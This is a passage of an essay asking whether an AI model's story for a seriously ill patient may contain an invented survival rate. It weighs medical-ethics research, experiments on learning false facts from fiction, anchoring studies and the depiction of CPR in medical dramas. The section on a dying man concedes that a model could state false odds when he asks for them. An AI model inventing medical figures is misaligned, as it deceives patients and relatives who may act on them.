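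Experiments can separate cause from effect, but they are less realistic than real consultations. In two experiments covered by the 2020 review, healthy women showed physical signs of stress when a doctor in a video told a patient that her cancer was incurable. In another, 104 women, about half of whom had or had had breast cancer, watched consultations with and without explicit survival numbers. The numbers left them less uncertain and, on average, no more anxious, although women who habitually seek out detailed information reacted worse than the others. Hearing that an illness is incurable seems to cause at least brief distress, but survival numbers may add little to it.

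A patient's true prognosis can also be better than they fear. Among the Toronto patients who had died by the time of the analysis, 36 percent had underestimated how long they would live, and 17 percent had overestimated it.

Even if the Chilean result is causal, and knowing does make people more depressed, it would support only the conclusion that a story shouldn't force the true survival rate on the woman. To justify a false figure, a defender would need evidence that patients fare better with one than with no figure, and none of these studies compared the two.

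### Leaving a figure out and making one up

Some ethicists doubt that the difference between silence and falsehood matters much. Cox and Fritz (2016), in *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies*, describe two medical students who each want to put a tube into a patient's vein for the first time. One tells her patient she has done it before. The other fears her patient would refuse, so she says nothing about her experience and he assumes she has done it before. Both patients consent because of the same false belief, which the students intended them to have. Cox and Fritz see no significant moral difference between the students and conclude that doctors who intentionally withhold relevant information deserve the same scrutiny as doctors who lie. *Avoiding Deception and Nondisclosure in Clinical Practice* likewise cites withholding a terminal prognosis to maintain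 hope as an example of deception.

If that view is right, leaving out the survival rate, as critics of Rosa's doctor want the model to do, would be no better than making one up.

But the students are alike because their patients end up with the same false belief, whereas the two versions of Rosa's story don't leave the woman in the same position. If the story contains no survival rate, she still believes whatever her oncologist has led her to believe about the drug. If it contains "seven in ten", she may believe something new and false. Cox and Fritz discuss the reply that silence merely fails to correct a mistake. They reject it for cases like the students', where silence produces the mistake, but a story without numbers doesn't produce one.

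They also report a condition from the philosopher Piers Benn, that concealment deceives only when people would reasonably expect to be told. A patient expects a student to mention that she has never done the procedure, but nobody expects a story about a woman and her vegetable garden to include the survival rate for her chemotherapy. If the woman asked the model directly what her chances were, though, an evasive answer could mislead her as badly as a false one. The model could still tell her gently, or ask how much she wants to know, as Anthropic suggests for people facing a difficult diagnosis.

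People seem divided on whether lying is worse than misleading someone with true statements, but much less divided on lying by doctors. In *Lay attitudes toward deception in medicine*, Pugh, Kahane and colleagues (2015) surveyed 200 Americans online about a doctor who gives a patient a sugar pill. When the doctor said, truthfully, that the pill had helped other people and didn't mention that it was sugar, just over half found this acceptable. When the doctor claimed that it was an active medicine, 82.5 percent objected if the patient had a cold and 75.5 percent if the patient had chronic neck pain. When asked about deception in general, about four in ten thought it worse to deceive with false information than with misleading truths, and about as many thought the two equally bad. A survey can't settle the ethics, but this one suggests that people who tolerate some kindly vagueness from a doctor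 would not accept an invented fact.

A patient's wish not to know is a good reason to keep the real survival rate out of a story, and an equally good reason to keep out a false one. A woman who reads that "seven in ten are alive after five years" can work out that three in ten are dead. Even if she had managed not to think about her odds all week, she may start to wonder which group she is in. The Australian patients who refused figures because nobody can predict survival accurately would have even less use for one that a model had made up. Anyone who defends invented figures by appealing to the wish not to know has to explain why it should exclude true figures but allow false ones. The only available answer is that the false ones are more comforting, so the defence still depends on the argument from comfort.

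### A patient with no decisions left

The critics' argument depends heavily on the woman's choice about chemotherapy, so a fair test of it should use a case without such a choice. Suppose a man dying at home has a few weeks to live. He has stopped treatment, signed his will and said what he wanted to say to his children. He asks a model for a story about someone with his cancer who gets better, and adds that he wants to believe it. The model writes that seven in ten people with this cancer recover.

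Much of what counted against the figure in the woman's case doesn't apply to the man's. He can't make a worse medical choice because of it, and he may not live long enough to find out that it is false. People in his position also seem to care less about such numbers. In the survey by Hagerty and colleagues, patients whose oncologists expected them to live only weeks or months were less likely than the others to want to know their chance of surviving a year.

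One reply is that people almost always have decisions left to make. A patient quoted in *What outcomes do studies use to measure the impact of prognostication* said that with some idea of the time left, "you can put your life in order". D'Andria Ursoleo, Bottussi and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating about the end of life*, also mention arrangements for family members and caregivers. A patient who expects to recover might tell his sister to come in the summer when she ought to come this week. This is a good reply for most dying patients, but it doesn't apply to the man in the earlier example, who has already seen his sister.

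Much depends on what he means by wanting to believe. He may want what readers usually want from a story, to be absorbed in it and feel for an hour that recovery is possible. He doesn't need a statistic for that. People can hope for things they don't expect, and The Conversation's *Incurable but not hopeless* explains that when researchers ask patients about their prognosis, they have trouble telling whether the answers reflect hopes or beliefs.

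The user may instead want the model to talk him out of what he knows about his odds. If he says so, he is like the user who knowingly asks for wonderful odds, and critics shouldn't object to the model giving him an invented figure.

This concession covers only a man who has asked for false odds and has nothing left to decide. A model that has only a few lines of text to go on can check that he asked, but not whether he still has decisions to make, such as signing a will. If it routinely invented figures for people who sound as though they are dying, it would also invent them for people on a third line of chemotherapy who are considering a fourth.

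Pugh and colleagues gave their respondents a similar case, in which the family of an 85-year-old woman with terminal cancer and a few weeks to live asks the doctor not to tell her. Respondents generally supported telling patients distressing news in full, but more strongly when the illness was chronic. They seem to have felt, as defenders of comfort do, that the truth matters less when there is little time left to use it, but they didn't conclude that it stops mattering.

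### If the patient finds out

The woman who asked for Rosa's story probably has months to live, which is long enough to learn the real survival rate. Her oncologist may mention it at the next appointment, or she may look up the drug. Some people interviewed for a study in India, described in *Communication in cancer care*, opposed hiding a cancer diagnosis because they thought patients would find out sooner or later.

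She would then get the bad news after believing something much better, which could make it harder to bear than if she had never read the story. The oncologist would have to deliver it, and might seem to be taking something away from her. She might also stop trusting what the model had told her about other things, such as which side effects need a call to the hospital, even where it was right.

All this is inference, because nobody has studied patients who discover that a figure in a story was invented. The closest evidence comes from *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, in which researchers asked patients and doctors how they would feel about learning afterwards that a hypothetical drug trial had deceived them. Several were angry at the idea. One patient called it "such a serious undermining of trust" that no benefit could make up for it,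 and a family doctor said of trust that "once it's contaminated its contaminated". Trial participants are promised honesty in a way that readers of a story are not, so the woman may be less angry than they were.

She might shrug and say it was only a story, but then the figure can't have comforted her much. The more firmly she believed it, the worse it will be to discover that it was invented.

### What relatives take from the story

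Even if the woman has agreed to an invented figure, her husband hasn't, and he may find Rosa's story printed out on the kitchen table. He will read it without seeing the request that produced it, and he may not know that a model wrote it. He may also be the person who speaks for her when she is too ill to do so herself.

Medical ethicists have considered a similar deception. In a "faux code", a patient and the medical team agree that nobody will attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which is meant to restart a stopped heart, but they let the family believe that the team will do everything it can. Although the patient has consented, *Against Offering "Faux Codes"* rejects the practice because the clinicians would still be deceiving the family, and because endorsing such plans would erode trust in the hospital and in health care generally. The husband is in the family's position, except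 that nobody intended to deceive him.

Relatives also need to know how uncertain a prognosis is. In their research review *Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness*, Etkind, Weetman and colleagues (2026) warn that patients and families can suffer distress and find decisions harder when clinicians don't discuss uncertainty properly. An invented "seven in ten" hides that uncertainty because it looks like something doctors have measured. A false figure can't help patients and families choose well. A later section covers how far beliefs about survival change their choices.

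The dying man has no decisions left to make, but an invented figure in his story could still affect his wife's. If his breathing gets worse at two in the morning, she will have to decide whether to call an ambulance. If she has read in the story that seven in ten people recover, she may well call one, and he may die in the hospital he had chosen to avoid.

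## Do readers come to believe facts stated in fiction?

An invented figure in Rosa's story can affect the woman's decisions, or her husband's, only if one of them treats it as true in real life. Psychologists have tested for more than thirty years whether readers do this. The stories in their experiments contain facts about oceans, capital cities and toothbrushing, and most of the readers are healthy students. Nobody has run such an experiment with survival figures or with seriously ill readers, so applying the results to the woman is an inference.

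### The standard experiment

Researchers write short, realistic stories and work a few dozen facts into them, often in dialogue. Each fact has a true, a false and a neutral version. For example, in the true version of one fact, a character dreams of sailing across the Pacific, the world's largest ocean. The false version replaces the Pacific with the Atlantic, and the neutral version mentions only "the world's largest ocean". Every participant reads a mixture of true, false and neutral versions, and the researchers rotate which participants get which version of each fact.

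After the stories, participants spend several minutes on unrelated puzzles so that they can't hold the text in mind. Then they take a general-knowledge test, and the researchers usually tell them not to guess. Only some of the questions concern facts from the stories. The researchers count how many readers of the false version name the Atlantic as the largest ocean, and compare them with readers of the neutral version, because some people make that mistake anyway.

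In three experiments reported in *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003), people gave more correct answers after reading true facts in stories and more wrong answers after reading false ones, whether the facts were obscure or fairly well known. Readers were aware that they were using the stories, but reading a fact in a story also made them more likely to think they had known it before the experiment. This happened even with false answers that people rarely give without having read the story.

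Psychologists later reused 24 of these facts with 72 students. The students gave the false answer 36.5 percent of the time after the false version, compared with 4.6 percent after the neutral version. Correct answers fell from 31 percent to 21 percent, so only about a third of the new errors replaced correct answers. The rest replaced blanks and other mistakes. A woman who has no survival figure in mind could likewise adopt a false one from a story.

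Students who have just read "Atlantic" may write it on a test without much conviction, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily show what they believe. Other experiments get closer to belief by asking readers whether a statement is true in everyday life. In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) gave 28 students a 19-page story about a kidnapping, whose characters discuss topics such as whether seat belts save lives. The researchers had checked beforehand that similar students knew the right answers. Readers misjudged 14.5 percent of the statements when the story had given the true version, the same percentage as a separate group that read an unrelated story, which suggests that the true claims taught them almost nothing. When the story had given the false version, the error rate doubled to 29.4 percent.

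Most judgments were still correct after false claims. In later experiments with the same story, students also felt less sure of their answers after false claims than after true ones. Many may have come to doubt something they knew without believing the opposite.

Cancer patients are mostly much older than these students. Marsh, Balota and Roediger (2005), in *Learning facts from fiction*, compared younger adults, healthy older adults and people with very mild or mild Alzheimer's disease. False facts misled the healthy older adults too, but less than the younger ones. People with early dementia showed smaller effects, which were largest when the situation reminded them that the stories might contain the answers. The researchers concluded that picking up errors depends more on remembering the particular occasion of reading, while benefiting from true facts depends more on general knowledge.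 If the woman is in her seventies, experiments on students probably overstate how readily she would pick up the figure.

Readers also learn facts that a story only implies. In *Inferring facts from fiction*, Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012) wrote stories in which two references together implied a fact about the world. When one of the references was false, so was the implied fact. Readers drew these conclusions and used them on a later test, even when many sentences separated the two references.

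Rosa's clear scans could have a similar effect if a reader on the same drug concludes that it works within six weeks. The parallel is loose, because readers in the experiment made a strict deduction from two statements, whereas this reader would be generalising from one invented patient. But the experiment does suggest that readers can remember a recovery timeline as a rule even if the story doesn't state it as one.

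### Warnings and marked errors

In *Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006), students warned that a story might contain mistakes relied on its false facts as much as students who weren't warned. The researchers then warned everyone and gave some students stories written for twelve-year-olds, reasoning that easier reading would leave them more attention for checking. The easier stories made no difference to how much students relied on the false facts.

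Asking readers to press a key whenever they noticed an error did reduce the number of false answers on the test. Readers still repeated about 5 percent of the errors they had caught themselves, according to a summary of the study by Dreyer (2013) in *Research Bulletin*. Marsh and Fazio concluded that people can check fiction for accuracy but don't unless something keeps reminding them.

Pointing out which claims need checking can even backfire. In *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) printed some phrases in red, so that readers only had to judge the factual claims and didn't have to find them. The colour drew attention to errors without correcting them. Readers repeated errors more often when they were in red, including errors that contradicted well-known facts.

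Rapp and colleagues had more success with tasks that made readers use what they knew. They divided 96 students into three groups, which either just read the kidnapping story, corrected its factual errors with a pencil, or marked the errors with a highlighter. After reading false claims, the students who just read the story misjudged 19.5 percent of the test statements, the correctors 8.6 percent and the highlighters 12.5 percent. Salovich and Rapp later reported, in *Misinformed and Unaware?* (2020), that readers also relied less on false claims if they had first reflected on how easily such claims influence them.

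Correcting or highlighting errors helped only with the errors that readers caught. Students later misjudged false claims less than 5 percent of the time if they had marked them and about a quarter of the time if they had missed them. The second rate was no lower than that of people who had read the story without any task.

A student looking for mistakes can catch a claim that seat belts don't save lives, because everybody has heard that they do. But the woman could read Rosa's story carefully and still not question "seven in ten", because she has nothing to compare it with.

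A more specific warning might still help her. The warnings in these experiments told students that a story might contain errors, but not which statements were wrong. A note saying that the doctor's survival rate is made up would tell her which statement not to trust. None of these studies tested a warning that specific.

### One or two weeks later

The woman may not have to decide about chemotherapy until some time after she reads the story. Marsh, Meade and Roediger tested their readers again after a week and found that the stories had the strongest effects on facts that had also come up in the first test. Recalling a false fact once seems to have helped readers remember it. This suggests that a woman who repeats "seven in ten" to her husband that evening is more likely to remember it the following week.

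A German experiment is the main evidence that belief in false claims can grow over time. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, randomly assigned 58 people to read a version of the kidnapping story and 23 to read an unrelated story. The kidnapping story contained eight true and eight false claims. Half the participants rated their agreement with statements on these topics right after reading, and the other half two weeks later.

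On a nine-point scale, people who had read false claims in a story agreed with the truth 0.34 points less than people who had read an unrelated story. After two weeks, the difference was 0.61 points. Appel and Richter took this as evidence that the effect had grown. They also reported that the false claims made readers less certain at first, but that their certainty was back to its usual level after two weeks.

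The evidence for growth is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Different people answered at the two times, 29 in each group, and each average has a standard error of 0.13, so the difference of 0.27 points could easily be due to chance. The change in certainty over the two weeks wasn't significant either. The gap between true and false claims did widen by a statistically significant amount, but this was partly because agreement after true claims had risen slightly. The experiment shows much more clearly that the false claims still had an effect after two weeks.

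Others have repeated the stronger conclusion without much further support. *Stories in Action*, a review of research on how stories affect people, says that effects may increase over a week or two, but the only evidence it describes for this is an experiment with a kidnapping story, evidently the same one.

Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 studies that compared a story with a non-narrative message, such as a brochure, immediately and after a delay of one day to six months. Stories were slightly more persuasive overall, by 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later, so their advantage lasted but didn't clearly grow. They had no clear advantage at either time in changing beliefs, as distinct from attitudes and intentions. For fictional stories, the delayed advantage was 0.08 standard deviations, with a margin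 of error that just included zero.

The results compare stories with other messages rather than with no message at all, so they don't directly contradict Appel and Richter. They also shouldn't reassure anyone about Rosa's doctor. If a story is no better than a brochure at changing beliefs, a false survival rate could still mislead as many people in a story as in a brochure.

Psychologists call a delayed increase in persuasion a sleeper effect, and they have had great trouble reproducing it outside fiction. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, failed to find it in seven replications with 656 people. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, did obtain it reliably, but only when readers paid attention to a message's main arguments and learned afterwards that there was reason to distrust it. The woman knows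 before she starts reading that the story is fiction, so although the figure could stay with her for weeks, there is little reason to expect her belief in it to grow.

### Absorption or a forgotten source

There are two main explanations for why readers believe false claims in fiction. One is that a reader who is absorbed in a story stops checking its claims, because she is busy imagining the scene and doesn't want to break off. The other is that she remembers what she read for longer than she remembers where she read it, so she eventually recalls the claim without remembering that it was made up. If absorption is the cause, the most absorbed readers should be the most misled, and the effect should appear immediately. If forgetting the source is the cause, the effect should be small at first and grow as readers forget where they read the claim.

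Appel and Richter drew on both ideas but measured neither absorption nor memory for the source. Other evidence gives each explanation only modest support. In Oschatz and Marker's analysis, absorption accounted for a small part of the immediate advantage of stories and no detectable part of the delayed advantage. Rapp and colleagues found no correlation between how absorbed their students were and how many statements the students misjudged. Forgetting the source can't explain the immediate effect, since readers in the 2003 experiments gave the false answers even though they knew they were using the stories.

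Much of the immediate effect may have a simpler explanation. According to *More than true or false*, people often judge truth by intuition, relying on how easily a statement comes to mind and how well it fits with what else they remember. A recently read claim comes to mind easily, whether or not the reader was absorbed in the story.

Knowing that a story is fiction also seems to have little effect on how people read it. Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017), in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, told some of their 1,742 online readers that a story was based on true events and others that it was fictional, and found no difference in how the two groups read it. The study did not examine what readers believed afterwards, but its result gives no sign that labelling a story as fiction makes readers more wary.

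Absorption might even protect readers from some errors. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* points out that people following a plot may pay little attention to side details and so forget them. But a survival rate for her own cancer is unlikely to be a side detail to the woman, even if it is one in Rosa's plot, so she would probably benefit less from any such protection than a healthy reader would.

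### Where the effect weakens

Readers are less likely to use information from a story if it is fantasy. In two experiments reported in *Amazing Stories*, Horton, Rapp and colleagues (2014) put true, false and neutral statements into realistic and unrealistic stories, and readers used less of the misinformation from the unrealistic ones. Rapp has suggested that readers keep what they learn from such stories separate from their knowledge of the real world. In a later experiment, students also used less information from a fantasy story than from a realistic one, but their trust in each genre's accuracy didn't explain the difference.

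Readers also reject claims that are too far from what they know. According to an article in The Conversation on Rapp's work, a story may persuade people that the capital of Russia is St Petersburg but is unlikely to persuade them that it is Brasilia. Similarly, a woman whose oncologist has called her cancer incurable may not believe a fictional doctor who says that every patient is cured. "Seven in ten" is hopeful but moderate, so it may mislead her more. This too is an inference, since the studies of implausible claims used trivia.

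Some stories have no measurable effect on belief. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) had 37 people watch an episode of *The X-Files* before answering questions about conspiracy theories, while 41 others answered the questions first. Watching the episode didn't make people more inclined to believe in conspiracies. A study this small could miss a modest effect, but the result fits the idea that one story can convince someone of a fact more easily than it can change their general outlook.

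Readers can tell fiction from reality. *Memory of Fictional Information* argues that keeping the two apart in memory is a basic human ability, which children begin to practise when they start pretend play at about twelve months. The woman will not come away believing that Rosa exists. The statements readers come to believe in the experiments are general ones about the real world, and readers have some reason to believe these, since most of the facts in realistic fiction are true. Bartsch, who studies how audiences learn from entertainment, describes a combination of trust and vigilance, in which people accept a good deal and check what seems doubtful. A wrong survival rate would therefore mislead the woman only if it didn't seem doubtful to her.

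### Why a survival figure may carry over more than other details

Knowing the true rate might not have protected the woman, judging by experiments with trivia. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), Lisa Fazio and her colleagues quizzed people to find out what they knew, then two weeks later had them read stories that contradicted some of their answers. The false facts misled people equally often whether or not they had known the correct answer. People even missed some questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest confidence, although the researchers had warned them that the stories might contain false information.

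Ignorance therefore doesn't seem to make a false fact easier to absorb, but it does make the error harder to correct. Readers who know the truth can catch the error if something prompts them to check, as the students with pencils did, and they will probably come across the right answer again in ordinary life. The woman can't check this way, and she may never hear the five-year survival rate for her treatment unless she asks.

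A survival figure also makes sense without the plot. A reader doesn't need to know who Rosa is to understand that seven in ten people on this drug are alive after five years, whereas "Rosa dug up the last of the carrots" matters only within the story. The figure also answers a question that the woman reading the story is likely to ask herself, perhaps several times a day. This reason is an inference, because the experiments deliberately used facts that make sense on their own and did not compare them with details tied to a character.

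Researchers have looked more closely at whether readers are more likely to believe an expert, such as a doctor, though the narrators they tested weren't doctors. In one experiment, 52 students read a story told by a woman called Wanda, who was either well informed with an excellent memory or careless and forgetful. Students repeated her false facts 53 percent of the time when she was well informed and 39 percent when she wasn't. When 105 other students had to decide quickly whether statements were true, they accepted 71 percent of the false claims from the well-informed Wanda and 58 percent from the forgetful one. Expertise made a difference, but students still accepted many false claims from a narrator who boasted of her poor memory.

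The advantage of an expert speaker has been tested for narrators, so applying it to Rosa's doctor, who appears only briefly and doesn't narrate the story, is an inference. Earlier experiments on minor characters found that readers mostly ignored whether an informant was trustworthy, even when told to pay attention to it. Trustworthiness made a difference only when the instructions also asked readers to judge the characters explicitly. These findings may not apply to the doctor, because the experiments tested what readers concluded about other characters rather than what they believed about the world, and because a doctor's authority on cancer treatment is more obvious than a stranger's honesty.

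It is less clear how readers respond when a story's setting matches their own life. Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997) found that students accepted false claims from a story set at another university but not from one set at their own, as if the familiar setting had made them more careful. If that finding were reliable, a story about the woman's own illness might put her on guard. But Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999) repeated the experiment three times for *Fictional narratives change beliefs*, and readers accepted the claims in both settings. The experiments on fantasy show that realism matters, but not that a close match with the reader's own circumstances adds anything.

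The story's match to her illness might still matter because she hasn't been through the treatment yet. *Imagine this* (2026), a paper listed among Duke University's *Scholarly Works*, reports that people draw on memories of fiction when they imagine events they haven't experienced. When the woman tries to picture her sixth week of chemotherapy, Rosa's sixth week may be the only one she can remember. That would be a reason to worry about the recovery timeline as much as the survival rate, but this is again an inference.

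A seriously ill reader wants a hopeful survival figure to be true. No experiment on learning from fiction has tested readers with so much at stake, but psychologists have studied how people treat welcome and unwelcome medical news. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Ditto and Lopez had students test their own saliva for a made-up enzyme deficiency. Students who believed their result was bad took longer to accept it and were more likely to repeat the test than students who believed it was good. A seriously ill reader may likewise scrutinize a hopeful figure less than a frightening one.

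High stakes could also have the opposite effect. Someone who has already had one treatment fail may distrust good news and look the figure up because it matters so much, in which case the story does her little harm. The worst case is a reader who is too afraid of what she would find to look anything up, and so has only what Rosa's doctor says to go by.

People reread things that comfort them. In the 2003 experiments, reading the stories more than once increased the effect of the facts in them. Research outside fiction also finds that a statement seems truer to people who have met it before. *Illusory implications* describes this illusory truth effect as consistent and robust. Repetition is the best tested of the reasons, although the tests used trivia, not survival figures. It is still an inference that patients would reread a consoling story often enough for it to matter.

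### How a number can pull an estimate

The woman might disbelieve the doctor's figure and still overestimate her chances because of what psychologists call anchoring. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the best-known demonstration. People watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65, even though the number on the wheel obviously had no bearing on the question.

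Anchoring has held up well in replications. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated well-known experiments with 36 groups of participants and found strong effects for its four anchoring questions.

Suppose the woman assumes that seven in ten was made up for the story and that the real figure is lower. If she adjusts down from 70 percent, she may stop at 45. The true share alive at five years is probably far below half, so her estimate would still be much too hopeful, even though she was properly sceptical of the story.

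In most anchoring experiments, however, researchers first ask people whether the true value is higher or lower than the anchor, as Tversky and Kahneman did. The evidence is weaker for numbers that people merely come across. Critcher and Gilovich (2008) found that people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, but Shanks and colleagues (2020) found little or no evidence of similar effects on price estimates. If the woman reads past the doctor's remark, it may not shift her estimate at all. It is more likely to do so if she stops to ask whether her own chances could be that good, since she is then making the same comparison that the researchers ask for. No one has tested whether a number spoken by a fictional doctor anchors a patient's view of her own prognosis.

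## What medical drama shows, and what viewers expect, about survival

Medical drama is the closest human precedent for Rosa's story because it is fiction about serious illness, much of it realistic, and the audience sees who lives and who dies. Researchers have compared its survival rates with those of real patients, mostly for coma and for cardiac arrest treated with CPR.

### Cardiac arrest on screen

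Diem, Lantos and Tulsky (1996), in *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation on Television*, watched 97 episodes of three American programmes and found 60 resuscitations, in which 75 percent of patients survived the arrest and 67 percent appeared to survive to hospital discharge. The highest rates they found for real patients were 40 and 30 percent, respectively.

The researchers reached 67 percent by assuming that 18 *ER* patients whose fate was never shown had gone home. The show was set in an emergency department and seldom followed patients beyond it. Another 18 patients came from *Rescue 911*, which re-enacted successful real rescues. In the two fictional dramas, *ER* and *Chicago Hope*, only 4 of 42 patients clearly left hospital alive, and at most 22 did. *ER* viewers also had to imagine what happened to patients after their hearts restarted.

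Jaclyn Portanova, Susan Enguidanos and colleagues later watched 91 episodes of *Grey's Anatomy* and *House*, which showed 46 resuscitations. According to Medical Xpress' *CPR* (2015), nearly 70 percent of the patients survived at first, compared with about 37 percent in reality, and half left hospital, compared with 13 percent.

The size of the gap depends on which real patients researchers choose for comparison. In *Evaluating cardiopulmonary resuscitation in “The Pitt”*, Kulyk, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) list results from an American registry of more than 235,000 cardiac arrests in hospital, where circulation returned in about 70 percent of patients and 22 percent left hospital alive. Nearly nine in ten of the resuscitations on *Grey's Anatomy* and *House* also happened in hospital. Patients in the two dramas regained circulation about as often as those in the registry, but more than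 twice the share went home.

CPR succeeded less often in British drama. Gordon, Williamson and Lawler (1998), in *As seen on TV*, watched 64 episodes of three British series, in which 8 of 32 attempts at CPR succeeded. That 25 percent rate is realistic, and well below the 40 percent that Diem and colleagues treated as the upper limit for real patients.

*Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Chinese TV dramas* (Zhou and Feng, 2026) covers 39 patients, of whom 7, or 18 percent, were shown surviving long term. That is within the range of 9 to 20 percent that the paper gives for Chinese hospitals. The paper concludes that Chinese dramas exaggerate survival, but it reports long-term survival as 35 percent because it counts only the 20 patients who survived the resuscitation itself. The dramas never showed what happened to another six of those 20, so their long-term survival rate could be higher than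 18 percent.

The exaggeration is clearer in Brazilian shows. Padrao, Onuchic and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Brazilian medical television shows*, found that 43 percent of characters survived a cardiac arrest in hospital, compared with 17 percent of real Brazilian patients. But they judged the characters' condition at the end of the episode, when some real patients would still have been in danger.

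| Programmes | Resuscitations | Survived at first | Left hospital alive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ER*, *Chicago Hope*, *Rescue 911* | 60 | 75% | 37% shown, 67% assumed | Diem and colleagues |
| Three British dramas | 32 | 25% | – | Gordon and colleagues |
| *Grey's Anatomy*, *House* | 46 | 70% | 50% | Medical Xpress |
| Four Chinese dramas | 39 | 51% | 18% shown | Zhou and Feng |
| Three Brazilian dramas | 59 | 54% | 44% alive at end of episode | Padrao and colleagues |
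| *The Pitt* | 16 | 56% | 46% of the 13 with a known outcome | Kulyk and colleagues |
| Real arrests in American hospitals | 235,560 | 70% | 22% | Kulyk and colleagues |

Drama tends to exaggerate survival after CPR, especially in the United States, but there are many exceptions. *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in television medical dramas* (Ramirez, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) is the largest count and covers 31 series. Patients survived 62 percent of the 202 attempts whose outcome appeared on screen. But Kulyk and colleagues also list two counts with lower rates. In one, of 136 resuscitations on *ER*, 38 percent initially succeeded, far below what Diem and colleagues had found for the same series. In another, of 96 on *Star Trek*, only 12 percent succeeded.

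Critics have praised *The Pitt* for its realism. Kulyk and colleagues found that its characters check for a pulse correctly and never shock a heart that has no electrical activity. Yet 6 of the 13 patients with a known outcome left hospital alive, about twice the share in the American registry. Thirteen patients are too few to prove a bias. Still, a story can get the clinical details right and the odds wrong, and viewers who notice the accurate details have more reason to trust the odds.

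Dramas vary less in who the patients are and how they recover. Nearly two thirds of the patients in the 1996 study were children, teenagers or young adults, and many had gunshot wounds or had nearly drowned. Only one survivor had an obvious disability. *Depiction of Resuscitation on Medical Dramas* (Bitter, Patel and Hinyard, 2021) found the same pattern in three American series from 2015 to 2017, where only about 2 percent of patients survived with severe disability. Bitter and colleagues calculate that characters whose cardiac arrest had a medical cause were 4.6 times as likely as real patients to survive in good condition. The real patients had all collapsed outside hospital, where survival is lower, so the comparison overstates the gap for characters who were already in hospital.

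### Coma and the speed of recovery

Soap operas are much less realistic about coma than most medical dramas are about CPR. *Epidemiology and prognosis of coma in daytime television dramas* (Casarett, Fishman and colleagues, 2005) covers 64 characters in nine American soap operas who had been unconscious for at least a day. Of these, 57 (89 percent) recovered fully, five died and two remained in a vegetative state. Two of the five deaths later turned out to be faked.

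The researchers compared the characters with real patients from an earlier review. Among characters whose coma didn't come from an injury, 91 percent returned to normal, compared with 1 percent of the real patients. Among those still unconscious a month after an injury, the shares were 89 and 7 percent. The review dealt with the persistent vegetative state, so some of its patients were probably worse off than characters who woke within two weeks. The researchers also say that the rate of full recovery from coma without an injury is usually below 10 percent, which may be a fairer benchmark, and the soap operas are far too optimistic by that measure too.

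These storylines also contain a recovery timeline, although no character states it. Half of the 64 characters recovered within a month and 86 percent within three months. Of the 57 who recovered, 49 had no lasting impairment on the day they woke, whereas real patients usually need months of rehabilitation. A viewer who has seen several of these storylines might expect a relative to wake soon and be well immediately, just as a reader might take Rosa's sixth week as a rule. Casarett and colleagues thought it reasonable to infer some such influence, but wrote that the effect on viewers' beliefs was "not known".

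The neurologist Eelco Wijdicks and his son Coen judged only two of 30 films about prolonged coma reasonably accurate, according to the American Academy of Neurology's *Coma Misrepresented in Movies* (2006). They then showed 22 scenes to 72 people without medical training. In 8 of the scenes, most viewers missed important inaccuracies, and 31 percent thought a comatose person could tap out a message in Morse code.

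Twenty-eight of the 72 viewers (39 percent) agreed that if a family member were in the same situation, "it is possible that I would remember what happened in the ..." and would then "allow it to influence any decisions" about the relative.

The press release overstates the result by reporting that these viewers said they "would" let the scenes influence them, when they had agreed only that it was possible. People are poor judges of what influences them, so the true share of viewers influenced could be higher or lower. Still, the study shows that many people say they can imagine using a film scene in a decision about a relative's life.

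### What people expect

People greatly overestimate survival after CPR. KevinMD's *The public’s unrealistic expectations about CPR* describes a survey of 1,000 adults who read short accounts of cardiac arrests, including one in an 80-year-old recovering from surgery. Their average estimates of success ranged from 57 to 72 percent. Their estimates of long-term survival with neurological recovery ranged from 53 to 64 percent, but KevinMD gives the real rate as about 8 percent.

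In the same survey, 71 percent of people regularly watched medical dramas but only 12 percent called them a reliable source of health information. Either viewers absorb more from these programmes than they think they should, or their optimism comes from elsewhere.

Researchers in California surveyed 500 patients and companions in an emergency department waiting area, who were more like the woman and her husband. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Is CPR overrated?*, at least half expected CPR to succeed more than 75 percent of the time in every situation they considered. Television was the main source of information about CPR for about 95 percent of them, and only 28 percent had ever discussed it with a doctor. Experience of health care made no difference to their estimates. If the same is true of cancer, months of hospital appointments wouldn't by themselves teach the woman her odds.

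### Whether drama causes the optimism

Medical dramas exaggerate survival, and viewers are too hopeful about it. Some surveys support a link between the two. Zhou and Feng cite research in which weekly viewers of medical drama gave the highest estimates of survival after CPR and people who never watched gave the lowest. Bitter and colleagues describe a study of patients with chronic lung disease in which those who had learned about CPR from educational programmes estimated survival more accurately than those who relied on medical dramas, newspapers or the internet.

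Neither finding shows that drama changed anyone's mind. People who already have great faith in doctors may enjoy watching them succeed. People who choose documentaries over dramas may have more education or more interest in medicine. People in poor health are especially likely to overestimate survival, and they may also spend more time at home watching television. In the Californian survey, nearly everyone named television as their main source, so there was hardly anyone to compare them with.

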